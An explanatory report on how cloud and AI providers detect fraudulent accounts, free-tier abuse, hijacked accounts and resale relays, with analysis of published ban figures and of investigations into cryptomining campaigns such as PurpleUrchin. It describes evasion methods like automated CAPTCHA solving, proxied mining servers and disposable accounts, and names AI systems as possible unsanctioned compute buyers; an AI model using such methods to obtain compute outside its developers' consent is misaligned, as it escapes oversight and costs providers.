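# How well cloud providers detect fraudulent accounts and illicit use of computing power

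## How cloud accounts are abused and where abuse can be detected

Cloud computing is the rental of computing power, or "compute", over the internet. A customer opens an account with Amazon, Microsoft, Google or one of many smaller hosts, starts machines in the provider's data centres within minutes, and pays for the time they run. AI companies run models on such machines and sell the output, charging by subscription or by the amount of text. Both kinds of business accept customers they have never met, and both attract fraud. People open accounts under false names, pay with stolen cards, claim free credit repeatedly, break into other customers' accounts, or resell access to buyers the provider has barred. Many of them use the machines for cryptomining, which means running calculations that earn cryptocurrency. It is hard to establish how much of this providers detect, because nobody can directly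 count the accounts that went unnoticed.

### The life of an account

Opening a cloud account usually requires a payment card, which serves much of the purpose that an identity document serves at a bank. Google Cloud asks new customers for a credit card or other payment method, and in some countries it also checks a bank account. It says it does this partly to verify identity and reduce fraud. To confirm that the card works, Google places a hold of at most one dollar on it but does not charge it.

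Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has recently loosened this step. The fuller procedure, described in an AWS help article, requires an email address, contact details, a payment method, a billing address, a code sent to a phone, and sometimes a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups. In October 2026, AWS launched a shorter procedure that lets new customers sign up with an existing GitHub, Google, Amazon or Apple login, or with an emailed code. Most new customers do not need to provide a card, but AWS still asks some for one, with a one-dollar hold, to "help prevent fraud".

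Google gives $300 in free credit to spend over 90 days, and AWS gives up to $200 over six months. Both companies reserve the credit for people who have never held an account and limit what it can buy. Google's trial customers may not mine cryptocurrency or attach graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. AWS's free plan excludes any service that would use up the whole credit at once.

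Even paying customers face quotas, which limit how much of each kind of machine an account may run. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the version for its China regions, lists a default of five virtual processors for ordinary machines and zero for every family of GPU or AI accelerator. Amazon raises quotas automatically as an account builds up use, and customers can ask for more. Microsoft reviews requests for increases and requires a support ticket for some. A new customer who wants GPUs may therefore find it harder to get enough quota than to open an account.

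Billing comes last, after the customer has already used the computing power. Google Cloud's *Find out your Cloud Billing account type and charging cycle* describes one common arrangement, in which Google charges the customer's card when costs reach a threshold, for example $100, or on the first of the month if that comes sooner. After a threshold payment, Google raises the threshold for an account in good standing. An account that spends very quickly can exceed its threshold before Google charges the card. Cost details usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer, which also delays budget alerts and the automatic search for unusual spending.

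Larger customers get more time to pay, so the provider is in effect lending to them. Google Cloud offers monthly invoices to businesses that have existed for at least a year and expect to spend $40,000 a year or more. Invoices are due in 30 days, so a firm that starts work on the first of a month may pay nothing until about nine weeks later.

### Renting processors and buying a model's output

An unsanctioned buyer is a person, organisation or AI system that the provider would refuse, that is barred by law, or, in the case of an AI system, that its own developer would refuse. Such a buyer may want to rent a processor, where it can run any program, such as a cryptocurrency miner, a training run or a copy of a model whose files are public. The provider knows which machines the account has started, for how long, and roughly where their network traffic goes, but it has only a limited view of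 the programs running on them. *Head to the Cloud for a Head's Up on Fraud*, an older SecurityWeek article, attributes this limit to privacy rules.

The other is a model's output. The customer's software sends text to the AI company with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The company's own machines produce the reply, so the company can inspect every request and refuse it. The buyer can use a strong model but cannot copy or change it.

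Payment differs too. Since March 2026, new customers of Google's Gemini models have paid in advance by default, according to Google's *Billing* guide, and service stops when the balance reaches zero, though processing can delay this briefly. The $300 of trial credit no longer covers Gemini use. A new paying account can spend at most $250 a month. The cap rises to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment, and to $20,000 or more after $1,000 in payments and 30 days. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and the company may start new organisations on an "Evaluation" tier with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud.

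When customers must prepay, abusers gain little by abandoning a bill, and low starting caps limit what they can get from any single new account. Someone who wants a lot of model output without the company's consent therefore has reason to gather many accounts or use an established customer's. Because these abusers face different limits from miners on rented processors, and the staff looking for them have different data, a cloud provider's record against miners is a poor guide to how well AI companies that sell model output can detect abuse.

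### Four kinds of abuse

The simplest form of cloud account abuse is free-tier abuse, in which one person opens many accounts to collect the welcome credit each time. Investigators call it "freejacking" when the aim is mining. The provider bears the whole cost. An extra trial user of ordinary software costs next to nothing, but an AI trial uses processor time from the first request. Stripe, a payments company that sells fraud detection to AI firms, gives an example in *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products*. If a trial includes 10,000 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies meter text), one person who opens 200 accounts gets two million. Because no cardholder finds a strange charge and no customer complains, only the provider is in a position to notice, and each account may look harmless until someone connects it with the others.

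A customer can use computing power without paying if the account is billed afterwards. *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (Bakouch, 2026) describes a customer who consumes thousands of dollars of compute over a month, receives the bill and never pays. The provider again bears the loss, and its billing staff learn of it when a charge fails. If the customer uses a stolen card, the charge goes through, but the real cardholder finds it on a statement and disputes it, and the bank takes the money back from the provider. The cardholder may well be the first to report the fraud.

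When an account is hijacked, the real customer is billed for the attacker's usage. In 2023, Microsoft reported attacks in which the victims' compute fees exceeded $300,000. ConductAtlas, a service that analyses contract terms, reads the AWS customer agreement as making customers responsible for all activity on their accounts, authorised or not. A provider may share the loss by waiving some of the charge. Either the customer or the provider may notice the hijacking first. AWS's *What do I do if I notice unauthorized activity* is written both for customers who find machines they do not remember starting and for customers whom AWS has warned.

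Hijacked accounts attract thieves because they already have a payment history, a quota and perhaps GPUs in regular use. Microsoft's investigators judged that providers may be able to detect abuse of free trials, but that mining in a hijacked account is harder to identify because the intruder acts through a legitimate user. They also found that nearly all the stolen accounts in their cases lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of the password. Providers can encourage customers to fix this weakness, but can remove it only by making multi-factor authentication compulsory.

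Resold access differs from the other forms of abuse because it need not cost anyone money. A middleman buys a service and resells it without the provider's authorisation. In AI, the middleman often runs a relay, a server that passes customers' requests to the AI company through a pool of accounts. If the middleman pays list price, the company loses only control over whom it serves, which matters a lot if the end user is someone it has barred. If the middleman uses trial accounts or stolen keys, the cost shifts to the company or the keys' owners. End users get what they paid for and have no reason to complain to the AI company, so it may never notice a fully paid relay unless its staff look for one.

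### Where a provider can notice

A provider can first detect a fraudulent account at sign-up, before the account has cost it any money. It can check whether the email address comes from a disposable-mail service, whether the phone number already belongs to another account, and whether many sign-ups have arrived within minutes from one network address or hosting company. It can also compare device fingerprints, combinations of hardware and browser details that stay the same when a user switches to a new email address. Stripe adds mouse movement and typing rhythm to these checks. All of them work best against a person who reuses something, such as a phone number or device. SecurityWeek described fraudsters who made each fake account appear to come from a new device in a new place, which left the provider with no earlier record to match.

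Payment details are harder to invent in bulk. Stripe's *Free trial abuse* lists several warning signs, including prepaid cards, cards used outside the country that issued them, and a single card used for several sign-ups. A payment processor has more information about a card's use than any single provider because it handles cards for thousands of businesses. According to Lin and Wang's *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* (2026), Stripe checks whether a card was previously used for trials that became paid subscriptions and whether later charges to it succeeded. Where AWS now lets new customers start without a card, it doesn't get these signals until they upgrade, and it relies more on the email or login provider having done some checks.

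Once an account is running, the way it is used can reveal abuse. In one hijacking that Microsoft studied, the intruder deployed GPU machines across several regions in three hours. The user whose login was hijacked had never created a machine before, and the organisation had never used GPUs or those regions. Requests for more quota can give earlier warning, and in some cases they came up to a month before the machines were deployed. A connection to a mining pool, a server through which miners combine their work, is a strong sign of compromise. Constant processor load is weaker evidence, since a legitimate laboratory training a model also keeps its chips busy day and night.

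Most of Microsoft's signals are changes from a customer's past behavior, which a new account doesn't have. New accounts have to be compared with other accounts instead. Stripe's *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse* recommends recording device, network and identity details at sign-up and treating each shared detail as a link. When investigators confirm one abuser, they can follow the links to accounts that had raised no suspicion. This finds more of the abuse, but only after abusers have used some of the computing power.

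The last chance to detect abuse comes after billing, when a charge fails, someone disputes a card payment, or a customer asks about a strange invoice. This evidence is comparatively reliable, but it comes late. It also misses some abusers whom earlier signals can catch, such as those who stay within the free credit and are never billed, or resellers who pay on time.

### Catch rate, false positives and detection lag

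Three measures describe how well a provider detects abuse. The catch rate is the share of all abusive accounts that the provider detects. False positives are legitimate customers whom the provider flags or bans. Detection lag is the time from the start of abuse until the provider notices or stops it.

Companies more often publish the number of accounts they ban, which is not enough to calculate a catch rate. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts in a year and every ban is correct. It caught 90% of the abusive accounts if there were 1,111 of them, but only 9% if there were 11,111. If bans rise to 2,000 the next year, the provider might have become better at detection, or the number of abusers might have doubled. Finding the total number of abusive accounts requires a count that does not depend on the detector. For instance, somebody could open test accounts that behave abusively and see how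 many survive, or check a random sample of accounts by hand.

Other percentages can be misread in the same way. Stripe advertises 95% precision in blocking fraudulent free trials. Precision is the share of blocked trials that were fraudulent, so about one blocked trial in twenty came from an honest user. The figure doesn't measure how many fraudulent trials got through, and a system that blocks only the most blatant cases can have high precision while missing most of the fraud.

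Measures that catch more abusers also tend to flag more legitimate customers. An honest engineer may sign up through a privacy service, skip the tutorial and go straight to the most expensive feature, much as an abuser would. Stripe's *Free trial abuse* acknowledges that no single signal separates abusers from legitimate users who decide not to buy. Because each extra check deters some genuine sign-ups, Stripe advises firms to add checks gradually and calls the stopping point "a business decision rather than a technical one". If so, a provider with a low catch rate may be able to find more abuse but have decided that doing so would drive away too many customers.

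A provider can measure detection lag only for abuse that somebody eventually noticed, so the abuse that stays hidden longest is the least likely to be in the data. A provider with an average lag of two days might find nearly all abuse within a week, or it might find only poorly hidden abuse and never detect the rest.

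## The figures that companies publish on bans and blocked sign-ups

Companies that publish figures on abuse mostly count what they stopped, such as banned accounts, refused sign-ups and blocked free trials. Some add details that allow rough checks on the totals, such as how many banned users won an appeal. Stripe, Microsoft and Anthropic have published figures of this kind.

### Bans at Anthropic

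Anthropic has reported its bans for every half-year since July 2024. *Platform Security* (2025) gives the first count, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives the second. The January 2026 and July 2026 editions of that second page give the other two. The percentages in the table are calculated from the company's rounded totals.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of all bans |
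|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The total covers every kind of violation, so readers cannot tell from it how many of the accounts were fraudulent. Anthropic may ban people for breaking its Usage Policy (which governs what they do with its models), for breaking its consumer or commercial terms, or for using Claude from a country it does not serve. Because the total counts accounts rather than people, a reseller with 5,000 accounts can add 5,000 to it, while someone who tries to write malware or a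 paying customer who logs in from an unsupported country adds one.

Anthropic may also have widened what it counts. Its two 2025 pages listed only the Usage Policy as grounds for a ban, and its January 2026 page added the terms of service and the country rules. But that page reported only 1.45 million bans, so the new wording came before the big increase and cannot explain it alone. Anthropic may have gained users, improved its detectors, or faced more people who create accounts in bulk, including the networks of fake accounts it has described in separate reports. Bulk creation is probably the simplest explanation for ten million extra bans in six months, but the page has no breakdown by reason to confirm it.

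Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers parts of the Claude.ai chat service, describes some of the detectors. Specially prompted or trained Claude models, which the company calls classifiers, check conversations in real time, each for one type of violation. Other software compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. Both methods depend on what the user sends, so a classifier for harmful requests would find nothing if a reseller's customers asked only for ordinary programming help. Anthropic would then need other evidence, such as a shared device or payment card, to connect the reseller's accounts.

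### Appeals and wrongful bans

Anthropic overturned about 3% of the bans that users appealed in late 2025 and about 11% in early 2026. Neither number is a false-positive rate, which is the share of honest customers who are wrongly banned. That rate can't be calculated from Anthropic's page because the page doesn't give the number of honest customers, and appeals reveal only some of the wrongful bans.

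In early 2026 there were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. The 42,000 reversals are probably closer to a minimum than to an estimate of wrongful bans, because many honest users would not bother to contest the loss of a free account when they can open another in minutes. However, abusers can appeal too, and reviewers may believe some of them. If only one wrongly banned user in ten appealed and won, there were 420,000 wrongful bans, or 3.7% of all bans. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned, there were about 1.2 million, but they are unlikely to be typical because people who think they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

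The simplest explanation for the change from 3% to 11% is that Anthropic's faster enforcement also affected more honest people. Bans rose by about ten million between the two half-years and appeals by about 346,000, which left the rate of appeals almost unchanged, while the number of reversals rose 25-fold. If the additional bans had fallen only on throwaway accounts opened by scripts, appeals would probably have grown more slowly than bans. Anthropic could instead have become more lenient on appeal, or started banning people for lesser offences that reviewers are more willing to forgive.

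### How many sign-ups are abusive

Stripe has tried to estimate how common abuse is among all sign-ups at the AI companies it serves. It focuses on what it calls multi-account abuse, which Bakouch defines to cover both free-tier abuse and the use of several accounts to spread out activity on stolen cards.

Stripe's estimates vary a lot. According to Endigest, a service that publishes machine-written summaries of engineering articles, a Stripe analysis covering late 2025 and early 2026 tied 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies to suspected multi-account abuse. Emily Glassberg Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, also put the figure at about 7% in Every's *‘AI & I’ with Emily Glassberg Sands*. In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* on 29 April 2026, Sands said one in six, or about 17%. A day later, Bakouch gave 14% of new accounts in Stripe's *How AI changes the fight against fraud*.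 In May, Bakouch wrote that the share was more than one in six sign-ups.

Growth in abuse could account for much of the difference between 7.4% and one in six. If the number of honest sign-ups stayed level, abusive ones would have had to multiply by 2.5. Stripe reported similar or faster growth in a related problem, the abuse of free trials. Lin and Wang wrote that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times more abusive trials from November 2025 to February 2026. Sands described a fourfold rise over six months in the interview with Every, and said in the keynote that abuse had "more than doubled" over six months. These are counts of detections, which also rise when more companies adopt the detector or offer trials, so they may overstate the growth in abuse.

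Growth cannot explain why Stripe gave one in six on one day and 14% on the next, so the company was probably counting different things. Bakouch spoke of new accounts, while Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* reported the one in six as a share of attempted sign-ups. Blocked attempts never become accounts, so abuse should be rarer among accounts than among attempts. Suppose that 17 of every 100 attempts are abusive. If companies block three of the 17, about 14% of the accounts created are abusive. If they block ten, the share falls to just under 8%. A change in what Stripe counted could therefore produce nearly the whole range without any growth in abuse. The published figures are not enough to determine how much growth and the change in counting each contributed, and they are best read as a range from about 7% to 17%.

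None of these figures is a share of people. Roberts (2026) wrote in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft* that token thieves account for one in every six new customer sign-ups, but a few thieves can produce a large share of sign-ups. Bakouch described a fast-growing AI company where a single user had created more than 86,000 accounts and never made a legitimate payment. That case is also one of the few pieces of direct evidence about what companies miss, because the same person opened tens of thousands of accounts before anyone at the company realized what was happening.

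An average across AI companies also hides large differences between them. Lin and Wang found ten times more attempted abuse at AI startups that offer free trials, self-service sign-up and direct API access than at AI companies serving large businesses. An abuser looking for free model output has little reason to approach a company whose customers must first talk to a salesperson.

Stripe has a commercial interest in making the problem look large, because it sells Radar, the fraud detector behind these estimates. It presented several of them while launching new Radar features. The estimates also depend on Stripe's judgement of which accounts belong to the same person. The share of abusive sign-ups will be too high if its models link a university's students because they share a network address, and too low if an abuser leaves nothing that connects one account with another.

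### What a 90% accurate detector would catch

Stripe has also published counts of what Radar blocked. Lin and Wang reported more than 550,000 risky free trials blocked at four AI businesses in the first two months, and estimated that this had saved $4.4 million in compute, or $8 a trial. In the keynote, Sands reported 3.3 million risky trial attempts blocked at eight businesses in one month, which is six times as many per business per month. One customer can greatly affect such totals. Sands told Every that Stripe was blocking 250,000 fraudulent trials a week at one large AI company. The count of attempts may also include repeated attempts by the same person.

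Lin and Wang state that Radar predicts trial abuse with 90% accuracy, but they don't define accuracy. In statistics, accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct. High accuracy can be very easy to reach when abuse is uncommon. If 7.4% of sign-ups are abusive, a detector that never flags anyone is correct 92.6% of the time.

A stricter reading is that the detector is right about 90% of abusive users and also about 90% of honest ones. This is an assumption, and applying it to sign-ups is another, because Stripe's 90% refers to free trials. Under both assumptions, out of 10,000 sign-ups:

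- 740 are abusive, and the detector flags 666 of them and misses 74.
- 9,260 are honest, and the detector wrongly flags 926 of them.
- The detector flags 1,592 sign-ups altogether, of which 666, or about 42%, are abusive.

A company that banned everyone on this list would turn away more honest customers than abusers, even though its detector caught nine in ten abusers. Honest users outnumber abusive ones by more than twelve to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. With the same detector, the share of flagged sign-ups that are abusive rises when abuse is more common, reaching about 64% if one sign-up in six is abusive.

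In April 2026, Stripe claimed 95% precision in detecting fraudulent trials, far above the 42% in this example. If 7.4% of users are abusive and a detector catches nine in ten of them, it can reach 95% only if it wrongly flags no more than about 35 of the 9,260 honest users, or 0.4% instead of 10%. Stripe may have improved its model that much, or it may have meant something else by accuracy.

Abuse may also be far more common among free trials than among sign-ups in general. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of abusive trials and 90% of honest ones reaches 95% precision when about 68% of trials are abusive. Some companies may have had that much abuse. Sands described a large AI company where only 4% of trials led to a paid subscription and the "vast, vast majority" of trial users were abusers. If Stripe measured precision mainly at companies like that, a company with little abuse that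 installed the same detector would flag many more honest customers.

The definition of abuse also matters. Lin and Wang give repeated sign-ups and missed cancellations as examples of behaviour that breaks trial terms. A customer who misses a cancellation may be planning to avoid paying, but may also have forgotten. A detector can correctly predict that a customer will not pay even if the customer never intended to cheat.

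In the keynote, Sands came closer to giving a miss rate, though for other companies' detectors and not for Radar. At one AI company, 80% of the bad actors whom Radar caught had got past the company's existing provider, so the older detector had stopped only a fifth of that group. If the two detectors made independent mistakes, a fifth would also be a fair estimate of the older one's overall catch rate. But both probably find careless abusers more easily, in which case the older detector caught less than a fifth of all abusers. Radar may also have wrongly flagged some legitimate users, which would make the estimate too low. Stripe chose the example, so it may not be typical, and it excludes abusers whom both detectors missed.

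Sands also showed a chart of trial abuse at companies that adopted the trial protection in Stripe's Radar. Abuse rose steeply before they adopted it and dropped sharply afterwards. If Stripe measured abuse with its own models, as its other counts suggest, the drop covers only the abuse that those models recognise. Some abusers may have changed their behaviour enough to escape detection, or moved to companies without the protection.

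### The cost of blocking honest customers

Companies can often catch more abuse by applying a blunter rule, but doing so may also block legitimate customers. Many trial abusers use virtual cards, which are temporary card numbers that a bank or card service issues on top of a real account. Sands told Every that about 15% of legitimate card transactions at AI companies on Stripe also involve virtual cards, which people use for privacy and businesses use to control spending. A company that refused all virtual cards would block these payments too, although some of those customers would switch to another card.

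Companies tend to measure the benefit of blocking more readily than this loss. Sands told Roberts about a Stripe customer that blocked fraudulent accounts and saw the share of trial users who went on to pay rise from one in 25 to one in three. If the company lost no paying customers, it must have removed 22 of every 25 trial users. Those 22 were not necessarily all abusers, because turning away honest people who would have tried the product and decided against it improves the ratio just as much. The ratio can also rise while the number of paying customers falls, as long as the number of trials falls by a larger proportion.

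Jacob Witt, a product manager at Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, said in Stripe's talk with Bakouch that the company once offered generous trials without asking for a card. The cost of running models for trial users then approached or exceeded the cost of serving some groups of paying customers. Cursor began to require a card, which reduced conversion to paid plans less than it had feared. It later dropped trials and kept a free plan that allows only a few requests. Witt said Cursor now has more than 200 rules in Radar and still sees people take over accounts or join a paying customer's team under false pretences.

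Cursor's experience also shows why complaints are a poor measure of wrongful blocking. Some users had been exploiting a billing rule that favoured customers when something went wrong. When Cursor closed the loophole, its forum filled for two days with persuasive protests from people who said they were honest customers. The company nearly reversed its decision, but staff then realised that a person could hardly have noticed the change without having exploited the rule deliberately and repeatedly. They concluded that bots had produced much of the outcry. Witt did not say how many of the complainants were real. Anthropic's reviewers face a similar problem with 398,000 appeals, some of which are presumably convincing but dishonest.

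Requiring a card or ending free trials affects every new customer, including honest ones, but no company records the honest customers it loses this way as wrongful bans. Counts of appeals also leave out people who give up at the sign-up page, such as a student without a credit card. Roberts reported that some AI startups had ended free trials because of abuse, which limited their growth.

### Blocked sign-ups at Microsoft

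Anthropic's and Stripe's figures mostly concern the sale of model output. Microsoft runs Azure, one of the largest services for renting processors, and its sign-up figures are much larger. According to Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025), between April 2024 and April 2025 the company blocked about 1.6 million sign-up attempts by bots every hour, or roughly 14 billion over the year. It also rejected 49,000 fraudulent applications to become a Microsoft partner (a firm that sells or supports its products) and stopped $4 billion in attempted fraud.

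The hourly figure covers much more than Azure. A Microsoft account also gives access to free email and games, and a bot operator may want accounts for sending spam rather than renting machines. Microsoft says the $4 billion combines fraud and scam attempts against itself and its customers, both consumers and businesses. It gives no separate number for people trying to obtain computing power.

Even as a measure of sign-up fraud in general, 1.6 million an hour is hard to interpret. Software can repeat a failed attempt thousands of times at almost no cost, so the total may reflect the persistence of a few operators. The same total is also consistent with very different numbers of successful sign-ups. If Microsoft stopped 99.9% of bot attempts, about 1,600 an hour got through, or 14 million a year; if it stopped 99%, about ten times as many got through.

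Practical 365, a website for administrators of Microsoft's business software, reported from Microsoft's data that the company received 15.9 billion requests to create accounts in the first half of 2025 and that bots made more than 90% of them. That is about 3.3 million bot requests an hour, twice the number that Microsoft said it blocked. Comparing the two figures does not give a reliable catch rate, because they do not cover the same attempts. The periods overlap for only a few months, bot traffic may have grown, and Microsoft may stop many requests at a later step that its count of blocked requests leaves out.

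Microsoft reports both a count and a percentage for another product, Quick Assist, a Windows tool that lets one person control another's computer remotely. It blocks an average of 4,415 suspicious connections a day, or about 5.46% of all attempts, which implies about 81,000 attempts a day. The percentage doesn't show how many scams get through, but it would at least show whether a rise in blocks came from more traffic or from stricter screening. Anthropic's ban totals would be easier to interpret with a similar figure for all accounts.

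Microsoft repeated the 1.6 million figure in its October 2025 report, where it described the sign-ups as "bot-driven or fake". In the next *Digital Defense Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) opens with different measures, including 5.2 billion emails screened and 31 million identity risk detections analysed each day. These headline figures do not include blocked sign-ups, so they do not update the earlier count.

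The published figures don't show how well Amazon, Google Cloud and the specialist GPU hosts perform, and they provide little information about OpenAI. Stripe named OpenAI and Anthropic in the keynote as users of Radar, but its estimates of abusive sign-ups combine all the AI companies it serves. Microsoft's totals combine attempts to open free mailboxes with attempts to rent GPUs.

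## Outside investigations of mining on free and unpaid accounts

Counts of banned accounts omit the abusive accounts that a company missed, but miners leave evidence that outsiders can see. They keep their programs in public code repositories, and many cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger. From 2021 onwards, journalists, academics and security firms used such evidence to find mining operations whose size the providers had not disclosed. Most of these operations ran on services that give software developers small amounts of free computing power.

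### The 2021 wave

Continuous integration (CI) services build and test a program each time its developers change the code. The service starts a temporary machine, runs the commands the developers listed, and shuts the machine down. By 2020 many CI companies gave users some free machine time, often with extra for open-source projects. To use this time for mining, a miner only had to present a mining program as one step of a build.

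In May 2021, The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* named ten services that miners had abused, including GitHub and GitLab, the two largest coding platforms, as well as Microsoft's Azure and small firms such as Sourcehut and LayerCI. Miners registered, mined until the free allowance ran out, and registered again. An engineer at CodeShip, another continuous integration company, said miners also bought accounts there and ran them at full capacity, because CodeShip's small fees were far below the cost of renting machines from AWS.

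The companies could see from long queues that someone was taking too much capacity before they could identify everyone responsible and work out which jobs to stop. In *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (2020), Travis CI blamed miners and other abusers for tying up its build queues. Sourcehut said that people were submitting huge numbers of jobs from dozens of accounts and deliberately evading its abuse detection, while ordinary users waited.

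LayerCI traced two of the miners through their public code. One user had a single repository (a project folder on GitHub) that an automatic task changed every hour, 717 times in one month. Each change started builds that mined on four other companies' free services. At the currency's peak price in April 2021, this earned about $77 a month. Each of these companies had records of only its own share of the work, which could pass for a keen developer's frequent testing.

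The second user ran a miner inside an automated web browser. This was harder to spot than an ordinary mining program because legitimate CI customers also run browsers to test their websites. Each copy earned about $2.50 a month. LayerCI calculated that 60 copies would match a full-time wage in Vietnam, where the user seemed to live. The company linked the wave of mining to the boom in cryptocurrency, whose total value had risen from $190 billion to $2 trillion in little over a year.

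Bans did little to deter these miners. In April 2021, ForkLog reported GitHub as saying that attackers kept creating new accounts as it blocked their existing ones. ITPro's *Monero miners target cloud-native development environments* described a group found by researchers at Aqua Security, a firm that protects cloud software. In four days, the group had set up 92 accounts' worth of storage on Docker Hub, a library of packaged programs, and 92 repositories on the coding site Bitbucket. In a later case, from 2022, Aqua Security concluded that a miner was using several GitHub accounts at once to make each one less noticeable and to have spares when some were banned.

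### Searching public code for miners

Li, Liu and colleagues, academics in China and the United States, made the most systematic outside count in *Robbery on DevOps* (2022). They searched GitHub repositories and CI services' build logs for the addresses of mining pools and for wallet addresses, the cryptocurrency equivalent of account numbers. A mining program needs a pool address to send its work to, and usually a wallet address so that the miner gets paid. *Ambush from All Sides* (2024), a later study of CI security, describes their tool as a scanner of build configurations and logs.

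The researchers found 1,974 cases of mining, which they grouped into 30 campaigns that mined 12 cryptocurrencies. The cases involved 607 GitHub accounts, 865 repositories and 104 wallet addresses. The paper's abstract reports 11 mainstream CI platforms among the victims, while their conference poster reports 23 platforms in all. They estimated the miners' revenue at more than $20,000 a month, an average of about $670 per campaign.

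Some of the mining lasted as long as 33 months. This is strong evidence that providers missed abuse, because anyone could have searched for the pool and wallet addresses, and the providers had better access to the logs. The study can't be used to estimate the share of abuse that providers catch, because it misses accounts that providers removed without leaving a public trace and miners who kept their addresses out of public code and logs. Its 1,974 cases are a minimum, drawn mostly from people who made little effort to hide.

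Li and colleagues also proposed a defence that does not require identifying the accounts that are mining. They considered reliable detection very hard because honest builds can use a processor as heavily as mining does. Their system, Cijitter, inserts small delays whenever a program uses memory in the frequent, regular way that mining requires. Mining involves solving a series of timed puzzles, so the delays may make a miner's answers too late to be worth anything, while a developer is barely affected if a build finishes a few seconds late.

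In their tests, the average "delay ratio" for mining was 95.3%, with a range from 93.1% to 97.3%, and they concluded that mining would no longer be profitable. Among ordinary CI jobs, 94.3% slowed by less than 10%. The other 5.7% slowed by more, which affects some honest users, but much less severely than a wrongful ban would. The system also works only against people who need results quickly, since somebody using free machines for a calculation without a deadline could wait longer.

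### PurpleUrchin

In October 2022 the security company Sysdig disclosed a much larger operation, which it named PurpleUrchin. Sysdig scans the software packages that people share on Docker Hub, and one of them behaved suspiciously. By following it, Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, connected more than 130 packages with more than 30 GitHub accounts, 2,000 accounts at the web host Heroku and 900 at Buddy, a CI service.

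Some reports give a different number of GitHub accounts. HKCERT's *Massive cryptomining campaign abuses free tier cloud dev resources*, a notice from Hong Kong's computer emergency team, gives 300 instead of 30. Morin's own list of about forty GitHub usernames supports the lower number. TechTarget's *Cryptomining campaign abused free GitHub account trials*, for which Sysdig's staff gave interviews, also gives "more than 30".

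The operators had automated nearly every step. Their software filled in sign-up forms through a real browser, solved the puzzles meant to stop bots, received the confirmation emails, and made the sign-ups appear to come from many places around the world. Their miners connected to the operators' own server instead of known mining pools, and the server passed on the work without revealing the wallet addresses. Li and colleagues had searched for such addresses, so their method would probably have missed much of PurpleUrchin.

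Most of the GitHub usernames on Morin's list are made up of a few recurring words, such as "web", "app" and "linux", followed by strings of eights, sevens and fours. Anyone who saw the names together would suspect a common owner, but a reviewer checking one account at a time might miss the pattern. The operators later switched to random names.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then obtained more than 250 gigabytes of the operators' data. Its report *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, published in January 2023, attributes the operation to a group in South Africa that Unit 42 calls Automated Libra. The data contained more than 130,000 accounts at various hosts, including 100,723 at Heroku. Unit 42 traced the group's activity to August 2019.

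Sysdig had therefore seen about 2% of the Heroku accounts that turned up in the operators' files. The two counts cover different periods, and many of the 100,723 accounts may already have been inactive when Sysdig looked. Even so, the comparison suggests that any investigation relying on public traces may miss most of a group's accounts, since Sysdig's researchers were skilled and had found the operators' tools.

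At the peak, in November 2022, the group created three to five GitHub accounts a minute. At that rate, it could have created all of the known accounts outside Heroku, about 30,000, in four to seven days, so it can't have kept this up for long if Unit 42's data are close to complete. Unit 42 cautions that its count of GitHub accounts is an estimate based on limited visibility, so the true number may be higher.

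The peak came after Sysdig exposed the operation on 25 October. Exposure evidently did not stop the group from opening accounts, and neither did GitHub's sign-up checks. The group may have been replacing capacity it was losing elsewhere, since Heroku was due to end its free plans that same month.

### Short-lived accounts in a long-lived operation

The group was active for three years, but no single account necessarily lasted that long. Morin found that the group created and used its GitHub repositories within one or two days. GitHub gave each free account 2,000 minutes of machine time a month, about 33 hours, so an account that mined continuously would soon run out. Some of the repositories disappeared while Sysdig was watching, but Morin could not tell whether GitHub had removed the accounts or the operators had deleted them after reaching the limit.

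As a rough estimate, the group's Heroku accounts lasted about a week on average. Unit 42 found that the group had used Heroku since at least November 2021. If it opened its 100,723 accounts evenly over the following year, it opened about 276 a day, and would have taken about a week to open the 2,000 that Sysdig saw. The estimate assumes that Sysdig saw all the accounts in use at the time. If Sysdig saw only some of them, the accounts lasted longer.

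Detection lag has to be measured separately for accounts and for the people who run them, because a provider might close every account within a week and still fail to stop the operator for years. According to Unit 42, the group Automated Libra expected to lose accounts, so it built its system from parts that could fail without bringing down the rest and tried to use as much processor time as possible before losing access. A ban is a minor, routine setback for a group that can replace an account in seconds.

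The loss on each account was also too small to attract attention. Morin estimated that a free GitHub account cost the company $15 a month, and that accounts at the other providers cost $7 to $10. Paying an employee to investigate one for half an hour would cost the provider more than the account did. Morin told TechTarget that not breaking into anyone's account had helped the operators stay unnoticed.

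The loss is large only when added up across accounts. If all 100,723 Heroku accounts had run for a full month at Morin's rates, they would have cost between $700,000 and $1 million. Most of them probably ran for less time, so the real total is lower, but still far more than the loss on any single account.

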